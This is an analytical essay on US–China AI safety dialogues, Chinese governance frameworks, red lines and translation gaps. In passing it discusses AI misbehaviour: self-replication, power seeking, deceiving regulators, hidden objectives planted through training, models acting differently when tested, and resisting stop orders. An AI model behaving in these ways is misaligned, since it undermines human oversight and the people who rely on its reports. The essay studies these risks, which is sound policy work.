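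In September 2025 TC260, the committee that wrote the first version of the content tests, issued version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2024 version mentioned AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control only as an extreme scenario, and Geopolitechs described it as more like a declaration of goals and principles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the new version a "significant evolution" because it covered effects on jobs and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and introduced a system for grading risks.

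TC260 also added principles for trustworthy AI, which require ultimate human control. China Daily quoted Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who took this to mean guarding against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

"Loss of control" has two meanings in this framework, which an English reader could easily confuse. One of the listed threats is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. This means that the knowledge spreads to people who should not have it, which can happen even when the AI system works as instructed. In the IDAIS statements, the phrase means that people can no longer correct or shut down the AI system. Counting how often the phrase appears in Chinese policy will therefore overestimate how much of that policy concerns people losing control of AI systems.

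At least some of the experts who explained the first framework knew the scientists' work. According to Concordia AI, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory in Beijing, quoted Hinton and the IDAIS meeting in Venice in their commentary on the framework. They published it in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for AI to be "always under human control" and for officials to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

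Arcesati was not sure that Xi meant what AI safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal had published an essay that seemed to extend human control to preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was more inclined to see a change. In Lu's account, leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks, and officials thought the dangers of the most general models were distant while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Xi has given safety a prominent place. Lu left open whether the motive was strategic or opportunistic.

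Xi's private beliefs matter less for the dialogues than for a treaty, because a Chinese scientist takes less political risk by signing a text on the subject once the head of state has used the phrase in a public speech.

The strongest official language came in November 2026 from *Qiushi*, the same theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, ran under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differed from what people expected and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again on 27 November.

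jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collected reactions to the essay. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. But some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and Qing Yuan did not call for AI development to slow down. There is also a problem of translation, since some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The looser translation weakens the link to Western theories about self-improving AI, but the words about human survival are clear in either case.

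### An addition to content security

None of these texts drops content security as a concern. Qing Yuan's paragraph about human survival begins with deepfakes, forged recordings of politicians, altered historical footage, and false content that stirs up public opinion. It then lists attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, and finally the threat to humanity, which Qing Yuan calls more alarming still. The paragraph presents all of these as cross-border security risks.

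Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly said in a commentary for the Cyberspace Administration's website that Framework 2.0 was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily. The Carnegie Endowment described the Party's focus on "information content risks" as "unwavering". The content standard still had all its political categories when it took effect, about seven weeks after the new framework came out.

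The rules on the two kinds of risk also differ in legal force. The framework is voluntary, while the standard supports the filing that a public chatbot must pass. In January 2025, TC260 proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control as part of a draft plan for 24 standards, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on the guide. In July 2026, Lu still described China's requirements for general-purpose models as modest. So far, catastrophic risk has become more prominent in statements by Chinese leaders and experts than in what companies must prove before a launch.

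Chinese officials also use *anquan* for many things that are neither catastrophic nor political in the narrow sense. In February 2025, a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, grouped AI with natural disasters, cybersecurity, and food and drug safety under "public security". A researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, counted falling behind other countries in AI as a national security risk. Few Western scientists would call falling behind a safety failure, though many American officials would call it a security problem.

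Qing Yuan acknowledged that countries differ considerably in how they understand fairness, safety and the priority of development. According to the essay, developed Western countries start from the rights of the individual, while developing countries want to balance individual and public interests. As a result, governments set different ethical red lines on subjects such as autonomous weapons and deepfakes, and broad agreement does not lead to compatible rules. Colville's diagnosis is similar, though Colville would not accept that censorship is a matter of balancing individual and public interests.

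Qing Yuan proposed beginning with "low sensitivity" subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services that improve everyday life. The list does not include weapons or loss of control. The essay was about all governments, not dialogues between scientists, but it suggests that the Party does not share the IDAIS organisers' view of catastrophic risk as obvious neutral ground.

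Some of the Chinese signatories have stated their own views more clearly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao's warning that large models, once intelligent enough, "will deceive people", and Yi Zeng's statement that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, selected these statements to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they don't show how common such views are. But they are good evidence that Yao and Zeng mean roughly the same thing by loss of control as Bengio and Russell do.

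Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people about China's AI safety association, several of whose leaders have signed IDAIS statements. They thought its experts appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, but that the government probably backed them mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, the scientists mean what they sign, but their government may not give the statements the same priority.

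### Agreement without shared reasons

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement in a 1995 article on how courts decide cases. Judges with opposing theories of law often support the same ruling, and they avoid a quarrel by giving only the narrow reasons they share.

Sunstein also described agreements in which people accept an abstract principle, such as freedom of speech, but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. These are much easier to reach than agreements about particular cases, but they settle much less. A promise to make AI "safe" is an agreement of this abstract kind. If the signatories agree that no AI system should help anyone make a nerve agent, they have settled a specific question, even if one of them is thinking of human rights and another of social stability.

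Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. Some researchers worry about the present harms of AI and others about more distant dangers, and Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups work together on policies both wanted while keeping their separate outlooks. The idea carries over to IDAIS, but the division there is deeper than a disagreement about priorities, because one side's government uses AI rules to restrict speech that the other side considers a basic right.

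Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues discussed the division between East Asia and the West in a 2020 paper on cooperation in AI ethics. Yi Zeng, who later signed the Oxford statement, was a co-author. They argued that people often underestimate how much mistrust between cultures comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. They also thought that countries could cooperate in some areas of AI without agreeing in all of them, and could sometimes agree on practical matters despite having different values. They recommended, among other things, translating important documents and publishing them in several languages.

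Colville worried about the opposite misunderstanding, in which readers see agreement that does not exist. Better translation should help with both, but it can't remove a disagreement that both sides already understand, and the dispute over content security is largely such a disagreement.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) similarly suggests that meetings between scientists can "depoliticize" the conversation while governments' political values diverge. That seems right for questions such as whether a model can copy itself, but less clearly so for how much danger a society should accept. Scientists can inform that decision but have no special authority to make it.

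### Three tests for the Beijing red lines

For an incompletely theorised agreement to guide anyone's actions, the parties have to share the conclusion, even if they share nothing else. For a red line, they must have the same event in mind, agree on when it is serious enough to cross the line, and want the same response. The table applies these three tests to the five red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing in March 2024, using remedies that the signatories proposed at various meetings.

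| Red line | Same event? | Same threshold? | Same remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Yes. A copy that nobody approved is the same fact in either country. | Partly. A broad instruction from a user might or might not count as "explicit" approval. | Probably. The Oxford signatories wanted the system and all its copies shut down. |
| Power seeking | Partly. Both sides would count an AI system that seized money or computers, but perhaps not one that influenced public opinion. | No. The signatories did not define "unduly". | Unclear. They proposed nothing specific to this line. |
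| Assisting weapon development | Yes. | No. They did not say how large a "substantial" increase is. | Largely. The London signatories wanted refusals, filtered training data and access only for approved researchers. |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, for an attack on a hospital or power grid. | No. They named no sum for "serious financial losses", and "equivalent harm" is open to interpretation. | Partly. Both sides can repair flaws, but sharing information about threats requires trust. |
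| Deception | Yes. The line covers only misleading designers or regulators about the other four. | Partly. They did not say how often "consistently" is. | Partly. Both sides can test for it, but may not show each other the results. |

The scientists do best on the first test. Their red line on deception, for example, excludes content security because it covers only deception about the other four red lines. A model would cross it by hiding an ability to help with a bioweapon from the Cyberspace Administration, which is both a regulator and a censor, but not by hiding a willingness to criticise the Party.

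Other unofficial meetings support the judgement about weapons. After talks between American and Chinese biosecurity experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued the *CACDA NTI joint statement on shared priorities for strengthened biosecurity*. They described significant agreement on the nature of the risks and called for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology, with or without AI. In Brookings' *AI risks from non state actors*, members of the American and Chinese delegations to another dialogue discussed whether their countries could coordinate against the misuse of AI by such actors. That discussion would have been hard to have without a roughly similar picture of the danger.

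Power seeking is the most difficult line because people disagree about what power is. Suppose an AI system persuades millions of users to distrust a government without being asked to. Qing Yuan, who listed manipulation of people's thinking as a present security threat, might well say the system had gained undue influence. A Western scientist might agree if the system had lied, but not if it had told the truth.

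Almost every red line has a weak threshold, usually because a number is missing and not because values clash. Suppose researchers give 200 people without scientific training a harmless laboratory exercise that resembles a step in making a weapon. Ten of the 100 people who may use only the internet succeed, compared with 18 of the 100 who may also use an AI model. The success rate has risen by 8 percentage points, a relative increase of 80%. If the Chinese testers set the limit at a relative increase of 50%, the model crosses the red line. If the American testers set it at 20 percentage points, the model is well below it. Both teams have seen the same event and agree that it is dangerous, but they would make opposite decisions about releasing the model.

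Scientists could settle a disagreement like this without mentioning politics by agreeing on an exercise and a limit in advance. Governments might still prefer a limit that their own companies' models could meet.

The remedies raise a problem of sovereignty more than of censorship. The Chinese government has described the simplest remedy, switching a system off, in much the same language as the scientists. In 2023 its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (quoted in MIRI's collection). But the Beijing signatories also wanted international auditors to check each country's compliance. Qing Yuan wrote that governments should respect each state's right to choose how it regulates AI and should not impose a single model. Foreign auditors are hard to reconcile with that principle, and the US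 government would probably object to them too.

### The London statement in two languages

The joint statements exist in English and Chinese, so readers can check whether both sides signed the same thing. The London statement of April 2026 is useful here because Tsinghua AIR printed both versions on one page, labeling the English the original and the Chinese the official translation.

Most of the English text closely matches the Chinese, including the sentences on user privacy and loss of control. In one of the smaller differences, the signatories wrote in English that some damage from cyberattacks is "now likely" and in Chinese that it is already hard to avoid. The definition of a non-state actor and the figures near the end differ more.

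| | English | Chinese, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state actors | Individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI | Actors without government authorisation, whose motives include but are not limited to ideology and economic gain; they may be organised groups or individuals |
| Money at risk | Trillions of dollars | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
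| Lives at risk | Millions | Tens of millions |

The figures are almost certainly a mistake. The Chinese version makes the financial risk about ten times smaller and the number of lives about ten times larger, and it is hard to think of a political motive for doing both. "Trillions" would normally be 数万亿 and "millions" would be 数百万, but the Chinese text has 数千亿 and 数千万. The single wrong character 千 ("thousand") in each is enough to produce both errors. If the Safe AI Forum's own Chinese text has the correct figures, the error was introduced on Tsinghua's web page, not by the translators.

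The Chinese note's definition leaves out intent and capacity, and adds authorisation and motive. Mistranslating the English note would not produce these changes. The translators may have worked from an earlier draft or replaced the note with wording that Chinese specialists would recognise. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, uses a similar definition, in which a non-state actor is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". On this evidence, the Chinese note looks more like conventional arms-control language than an attempt to bring in content security.

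Western readers are most likely to worry about the note's mention of ideology. Chinese prosecutors have treated political dissent as a security offence, and the note's wording would cover a group of exiles that used a chatbot to write banned pamphlets, because the group would have an ideological motive and no government authorisation. But the statement as a whole is about malicious actors who carry out cyberattacks or make pathogens, so the pamphlets fall outside it in both languages. Ideology is also a common way to describe terrorists' motives, and the English text mentions terrorist groups too. The Chinese definition would be dangerous mainly if officials copied it into another agreement without the rest of the statement.

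The two definitions differ more seriously over people who work for governments. Suppose a ministry hires a private company to break into another country's power grid with an AI system. The English note covers the company, as a non-governmental entity with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, but the Chinese note does not, because the company has its government's authorisation. States often use such contractors so they can deny responsibility, and the victim may be unable to prove who gave the order. The American and Chinese officials setting up a channel for AI incidents will need to agree, in both languages, whether it covers such attacks. Otherwise one side could report an attack that the other says the channel doesn't cover.

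## Which political questions remain inside the catastrophic-risk agenda?

The IDAIS scientists left political content out of their statements, but some of the measures they requested cannot work without political decisions. A developer that watches for malicious users has to decide who is malicious, and one that aligns a model with human values has to choose the values. Some researchers also count mass manipulation and AI-enabled repression as catastrophic risks, but the scientists mostly left these out. Defenders of the narrow agenda can rightly reply that its technical core, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA, needs no shared politics, though the scientists' requests went beyond that core.

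### Who is a malicious user?

The London signatories wanted identity checks, misuse monitoring and the exchange of threat information across borders. In the text that Tsinghua AIR published, they also welcomed cooperation between developers, the police and bodies such as Interpol to identify and deter malicious actors. Such a system would involve five decisions:

1. The developer decides what to look for. A request to find flaws in a hospital's software is an obvious candidate, but the hospital's own security staff may send the same request in order to repair them.
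2. Someone decides which security staff and researchers to trust with the most dangerous capabilities.
3. Software flags suspicious conversations, and a reviewer decides what each user intended.
4. The developer decides what to report. A report may contain only a piece of malicious code, or it may name the user.
5. The authority that receives the report decides whether to block, investigate or arrest someone.

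The third decision is hard because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 million people use a model and 1,000 of them are planning attacks. If the software catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags 990 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so roughly 99 out of 100 flags are wrong. To find the attackers, reviewers have to consider who the users are, where they work and what they seem to want. The signatories recognised part of this difficulty when they asked developers to get better at "distinguishing legitimate from malicious use".

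American and Chinese reviewers could make these judgements honestly and still disagree. Suppose Uyghur exiles in Germany ask an American model to reverse-engineer a phone app that police in Xinjiang use to collect information about residents. Human Rights Watch published an analysis of such an app in 2019, and an American reviewer might well consider the request human rights research. A Chinese official would probably see separatists preparing to attack a police system. The official could say so without straining the rules, because the sample test questions Colville found treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power.

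The two sides can also disagree in the opposite direction. If a Chinese company with a police contract asks the model for flaws in the exiles' messaging software, the Chinese government may regard the work as authorised, while the American reviewer sees an attack. Each side could reach its own answer under the London statement's English and Chinese definitions of a non-state actor.

Even when both governments use the same word, they can disagree about what it covers. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government called for joint action against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal gangs. The US government could endorse nearly all of that, but the two governments do not agree on who the terrorists are. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, from one of its terrorism lists, saying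 there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group still existed. China objected and still treats the group as a threat.

The Chinese side also wants to share information. According to Concordia AI, the action plan released at the 2025 World AI Conference included a global framework for "threat information sharing" and systems for tracing misuse. The two governments could fairly easily agree to share threat information, but they would find it much harder to agree on whose names it should include.

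In police cooperation, Interpol's constitution partly addresses this problem by forbidding the organization to take part in political cases. But the rule was slow to protect Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur exile leader living in Germany. Interpol cancelled the wanted notice that China had obtained against him in 2018, after it had been in force for years.

The best example for defenders of the narrow agenda is the screening of DNA orders, which the London signatories wanted governments to make mandatory. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens, and the customer's opinions don't affect whether they match. Screening can become political when the company checks whether the customer has a good reason for the order. An American supplier might refuse a Chinese military laboratory that Beijing vouches for. But that dispute would be about trust between rival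 states, not censorship, and it would affect few orders.

The same approach works for some information about cyberattacks. A power company can block a malicious file or a suspicious server without knowing who is behind it. If governments shared only such technical details, the exiles would have much less to fear, but the governments would lose much of their ability to identify and deter attackers, which was one of the signatories' aims.

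Monitoring also has a technical limit. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad), Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) pointed out that developers who release a model's weights can no longer observe or trace how people use it. Open weights therefore make political misuse of monitoring less likely, but only by making all monitoring less effective. The exiles could avoid monitoring by running a downloaded model on their own computers, but so could a criminal gang with enough computing power and skill.

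### Whose intentions, and whose values?

The organisers wrote in their summary of the Shanghai meeting that researchers wanted advanced AI to stay "aligned with human intentions and values" (IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*). The Oxford signatories had asked for AI that followed its designer's intent and "appropriate norms and values", but the Chinese text on CHAI's website refers to social norms and values, with no word for "appropriate".

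The Chinese phrase is easier to read as referring to the norms of whatever society the system operates in, though it is an ordinary phrase and does not mean "socialist core values". A Chinese company could say in good faith that a model met this requirement by passing the content standard. An English reader is more likely to ask who decides what is appropriate.

Differences between Chinese and Western values matter a great deal for how a chatbot answers a question about Taiwan, but little for the dangers that worried the scientists most. Nearly everyone values staying alive, so a system that would let thousands of people die to finish a task violates the values of Chinese and Western scientists alike.

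If the signatories dropped "values" and asked only that AI do what people intend, scientists from both countries could sign the text without discussing Taiwan, but it would leave each developer to choose the values. Zhipu's model, for example, answered that Taiwan had no democratisation process. If the company trained the model to satisfy Chinese regulators, that answer was what its designers intended, and by that measure the model was well aligned. A Western model that gave a detailed history of Taiwan's elections would be equally well aligned with its own designers' intentions.

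The scientists would still have to say whose intentions count. In a conversation like Colville's, the user wants information, the company wants a model that regulators will approve, and the regulators want answers that support national unity. All three are human intentions, and the model cannot satisfy them all. The Oxford signatories chose the designer's intentions but added norms and values, presumably because they did not think obedience to a designer was enough.

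*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates the choice of values from the engineering by treating "defining the system's purpose" as its own research area, ahead of designing the system. Alignment research on loss of control needs even less agreement about values. A tester can give a model a long task, order it to stop halfway, and see whether it interferes with the order. A Chinese and an American laboratory should get the same result from the same model, whatever their governments' political views. In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati suggested that Xi may share the concern about loss of control, because he distinguished the risks "inherent" in AI from "secondary" ones. She thought this could mean that he worries about systems behaving unpredictably, but she was not sure.

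For tests like these, defenders of the narrow agenda are right that nobody has to agree on values.

### When does persuasion become manipulation?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence on advanced AI for governments. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, but it still has a section on influence and manipulation alongside those on cyberattacks and biological weapons. All four IDAIS convenors worked on the report, Bengio as chair and Yao, Russell and Zhang as senior advisers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a separate advisory panel, and the published list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

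In laboratory experiments, AI systems were at least as persuasive as people without special training. In one study of 1,242 participants, talking to an AI system shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking to a person. In another, AI-written propaganda moved opinion by about 21 points, and real covert propaganda moved it by 23. A study of policy questions with nearly 77,000 participants found an effect of 12 points. It also found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

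The evidence from outside the laboratory was much weaker. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found little sign that AI-driven manipulation was widespread or that it worked better than manipulation by humans. Developers who investigated influence campaigns that used their models found that few people had shared the content. Propagandists also have to distribute their material, which often costs more than writing it. Defenders of the IDAIS agenda can therefore justify leaving manipulation out without appealing to Chinese politics, because nobody has yet shown it to be catastrophic.

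The same scientists could contribute to a survey of manipulation without calling for action against it, because contributing did not require them to endorse a policy. Bengio and colleagues made no policy recommendations, took only technical feedback from their advisory panel, and stated that the report did not necessarily represent the views of any adviser or government. A Chinese adviser could accept that an AI system had moved opinions by 12 points without saying whether anyone should have stopped it.

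In their survey, Bengio and colleagues defined manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasted it with persuading them by honest and rational argument. They noted that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart, and left that dispute open. They added that training models to be truthful requires developers to define "truth", which they called "a thorny concept". Scientists who wanted a red line on manipulation would have to settle both questions, and would face the same difficulty with a red line on disinformation.

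Wider agreement on manipulation is also easier to reach when nobody has to sign a statement. Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed red lines on large-scale manipulation, and the organisers wrote in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) that the proposals had "notable support" but not full consensus.

Chinese researchers study AI persuasion and manipulation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) put most of the models it tested in the "yellow zone" for this risk, meaning they had crossed a warning line but not a red line. A February 2026 update with the same title covered ten newer models and included experiments in which AI systems tried to reverse one another's opinions or change one another's votes. Tse and colleagues, writing with Zhipu's staff, also adopted red lines on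 "large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation". The subject is therefore evidently acceptable for a Chinese company in at least some forms, although the Beijing statement, which Zhipu's chief executive had signed, has no such line.

The laboratory's proposed remedy can serve opposite political purposes. Its researchers trained models to hold their position when someone argues against it, partly to protect people's "cognitive autonomy". A model trained this way would resist a user who pressed it to endorse a conspiracy theory, but if it held the Party's position on Taiwan, it would resist a user with good evidence just as firmly.

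Disinformation has had little place in the wider US–China dialogues either. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote that it had "barely entered the conversation" and usually came up as an accusation. Dong's essay is in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). The centre had by then held 14 rounds of AI talks with Brookings, so its researchers were well placed to judge. Dong's colleague Sun Chenghao listed the loss of social trust caused by deepfakes among the risks the two countries share.

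Dong proposed three steps that would not require either government to give up its position:

- In a crisis involving AI-generated content, the governments would take a few hours to consult and check the facts before responding.
- They would make their technical standards compatible, so that each side could read the labels showing where the other's images and videos came from.
- Each country would publish more official records in a form that AI systems can read, so that models have reliable sources on US–China questions.

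The first two steps support the defenders' case. If someone released a forged video of an American admiral ordering an attack, both governments would need to know quickly that it was false, whatever their politics. Dong compared the consultation period to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which gave leaders time to think without settling their disputes.

The third step is much more political. Each government would decide which of its own records were authoritative, and the two would publish very different accounts of Taiwan. Someone would still have to decide what a model trained on both should tell its users. A narrow agreement can deal with forged evidence, but it doesn't limit persuasion through arguments, selective facts or official history.

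### Governments that use AI on their own people

Some Western researchers would also consider it a catastrophe if a government used AI to keep itself in power indefinitely. In the article for the China Media Project, Colville cited Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist, who listed among AI's catastrophic risks that it could help authoritarian regimes "manipulate information flows and carefully shape public opinion". On this view, the content standard is an early form of that danger as well as a different idea of safety.

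Sihao Huang, then a technology policy fellow at the RAND Corporation, gave a fuller version of the argument, which he credited to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that focuses on global risks. Modern economies need educated workers, which gives ordinary people some power, and rulers benefit from a population that can take part in politics. If AI does most of the work, rulers need the people less and have less reason to share power with them.

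The same reasoning applies to soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with obedient machines would not depend on their consent. Resistance would not be easy to organise under surveillance either. Huang described Chinese products that can follow a person across a city by their clothing and gait.

The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, which has not happened. China's educated workforce has not produced a democracy, so needing such workers is not enough to make rulers share power. Critics can also dispute whether permanent repression counts as catastrophic. If the word means mass casualties, supporters have to show that an unremovable government would probably kill on that scale, as some dictatorships have. If it also covers the permanent loss of political freedom, many Western scientists would agree that the risk belongs on the list, but the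 Party would reject that description of its rule.

The IDAIS signatories described the dangers in a way that mostly left out the argument, so they did not need to reject it. Suppose a ruler replaces the police with an AI system that obeys every order, then uses it to arrest all opponents.

| Meeting | Dangers the signatories described | Would they include the AI police? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | "Malicious or careless actors", AI that escapes control, and the weakening of existing institutions | Possibly, if the ruler counts as malicious or the police destroy a parliament or court |
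| Beijing | AI systems that cross one of five red lines | Probably not. The system increases the ruler's power and not its own. |
| Venice | Loss of human control or "malicious use" | Possibly, if a government can be a malicious user |
| Shanghai | AI that undermines its creators' control | No. The system obeys. |
| London | Non-state actors with dangerous AI, and briefly loss of control | No. The user is a state and remains in control. |

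The exclusion is therefore complete only in Shanghai and London. The Venice IDAIS statement does not limit malicious users to private individuals, so a reader could apply the phrase to a government. The Oxford text on institutions can be read the same way, though less easily in Chinese, where the translators used a phrase closer to "social mechanisms".

Some of the measures could even help such a ruler. Research that keeps AI under its operators' control would make the police system more reliable. The IDAIS statement from Beijing calls for registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A government could use the same levers against a model that produces criticism of it. China's filing system already provides such a lever, so registration would add less there than in a country without one.

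Western participants left repression out even though they were interested in it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes a ban on mass surveillance among its suggestions. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, was one of the three groups that organised the call and also helped to run the Oxford meeting.

Chinese writers also discuss concentrated power, but they tend to look for it elsewhere. Tse and colleagues wrote that open-weight models have the benefit of spreading the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. This is a serious argument about American companies, and it applies to Chinese ones too, but it does not cover how much power a government should have over its citizens. Huang noted that AI could undermine democracy outside China as well.

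The defenders' technical core covers one part of this risk. Bengio and colleagues described how someone with access to a model's training could give it a hidden objective of serving one person or a small group. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but they disagree about whether ordinary security would prevent this in practice. Neither Beijing nor Washington wants an army, a bank or a ministry to rely on AI that secretly obeys someone else. Scientists from both countries could work on detecting such objectives without discussing who ought to govern. But their tests would not stop a government from giving its AI repressive orders openly and by law.

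### From least to most political

How political a topic is depends mainly on how much people must agree about politics before they can tell whether someone has broken a rule, and also on whether the most likely violator is a signatory's own government. On that basis, the topics rank as follows, from least to most political.

| Rank | Topic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screening DNA orders | Whether a sequence matches a known pathogen is a technical question. Trust between states matters only when checking customers. |
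| 2 | Testing whether AI resists control or has hidden objectives | Both sides can run the same test, and neither government wants AI that disobeys it. |
| 3 | Sharing technical details of cyberattacks | Malicious code does the same damage in either country, but governments also carry out attacks and may hold back what they know. |
| 4 | Identifying forged images and recordings | Both sides can trace a file's origin, but a government could use the same methods to trace a dissident. |
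| 5 | Identifying malicious users | The two states agree about someone planning a pandemic, but not about exiles, activists or government contractors. |
| 6 | Limiting manipulation | Researchers can measure a change of opinion, but not whether the influence was legitimate. |
| 7 | Aligning AI with human values | Once developers go beyond survival and obedience, they have to choose between rival ideas of a good society. |
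| 8 | Preventing repression and extreme concentration of power | The likeliest culprit is a government, and a clear rule would condemn practices that the Chinese state defends. |

The order of the middle ranks is debatable. Monitoring comes before manipulation because governments can agree on its clearest cases, such as a user who asks for help killing thousands of people. A ranking based on how much harm a political disagreement could cause would put monitoring much higher, because a report that wrongly identifies a user as malicious could send that person to prison, while scientists can sign a vague phrase about human values without endangering anyone.

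## How else could the agenda be drawn?

Organisers who wanted to avoid politics could keep only the least political topics, such as DNA screening and tests of whether AI resists control. Or they could keep the present agenda but announce what it leaves out, define their terms before discussing risks, or move contested subjects to other meetings. Some critics want a much wider agenda, and others expect little good from talking to Beijing at all. Most of the published proposals concern the official talks, but scientists face similar choices.

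### A smaller, more technical agenda

The most detailed case for narrowing the agenda comes from MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which Brookings published in July. They wanted technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Neither side would make a concession in return for one from the other. Their first list had three risks:

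- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks;
- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to create or use;
- unreliable AI, whose invented facts, faulty code or bad advice could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

This proposal excludes American export controls, pressure on China to restrict its open-source models, and Chinese access to the most capable American models. It would also postpone any discussion of red lines until the two sides trusted each other more. The IDAIS scientists agreed on red lines at their second meeting, so this proposal is less ambitious than theirs as well as narrower.

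MacCarthy and Schonander took the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their model. In their account, Biden and Xi negotiated only when and where to announce it, because each government already had its own reasons for keeping humans in control. They use Matt Sheehan's word "parallel" for this kind of action, in which each side adopts a safeguard because it thinks the safeguard worthwhile, so neither has to check whether the other is keeping a promise. But parallel action works poorly when a safeguard is expensive to adopt alone. A developer that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a foreign rival that does not, so it would want assurance that the rival will wait too.

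Other proposals for the official agenda differ mainly in how much they ask of the governments. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment recommended starting with how to test models for extreme risks, since both countries' tests were new and mostly unstandardised. At a Brookings event in October, reported by China Daily, Sheehan suggested discussing how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, beginning with what was already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) set out the most ambitious agenda, calling for a way to define urgent safety concerns,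 shared research, and talks on controlling the speed of frontier development.

MacCarthy and Schonander thought it unreasonable to expect the next phase to produce the crisis mechanism with agreed red lines that the industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested. Two months later, the governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, though without Triolo's red lines. EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

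Qi Haotian of Peking University had already sketched a modest design in the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, for a channel that officials would use only to find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading. A message would give the time, the affected sector, the sender's confidence about who was responsible, any signs of fakery, and the steps taken to contain the anomaly. Officials would leave the question of blame for later. They could exchange such messages about a failing power grid without agreeing on anything political.

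A technical agenda has its own drawbacks. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a system without access to it, which people in Washington can easily take as a demand for American technology. If the dialogues exclude access, Chinese experts may end up discussing tests for models they cannot use.

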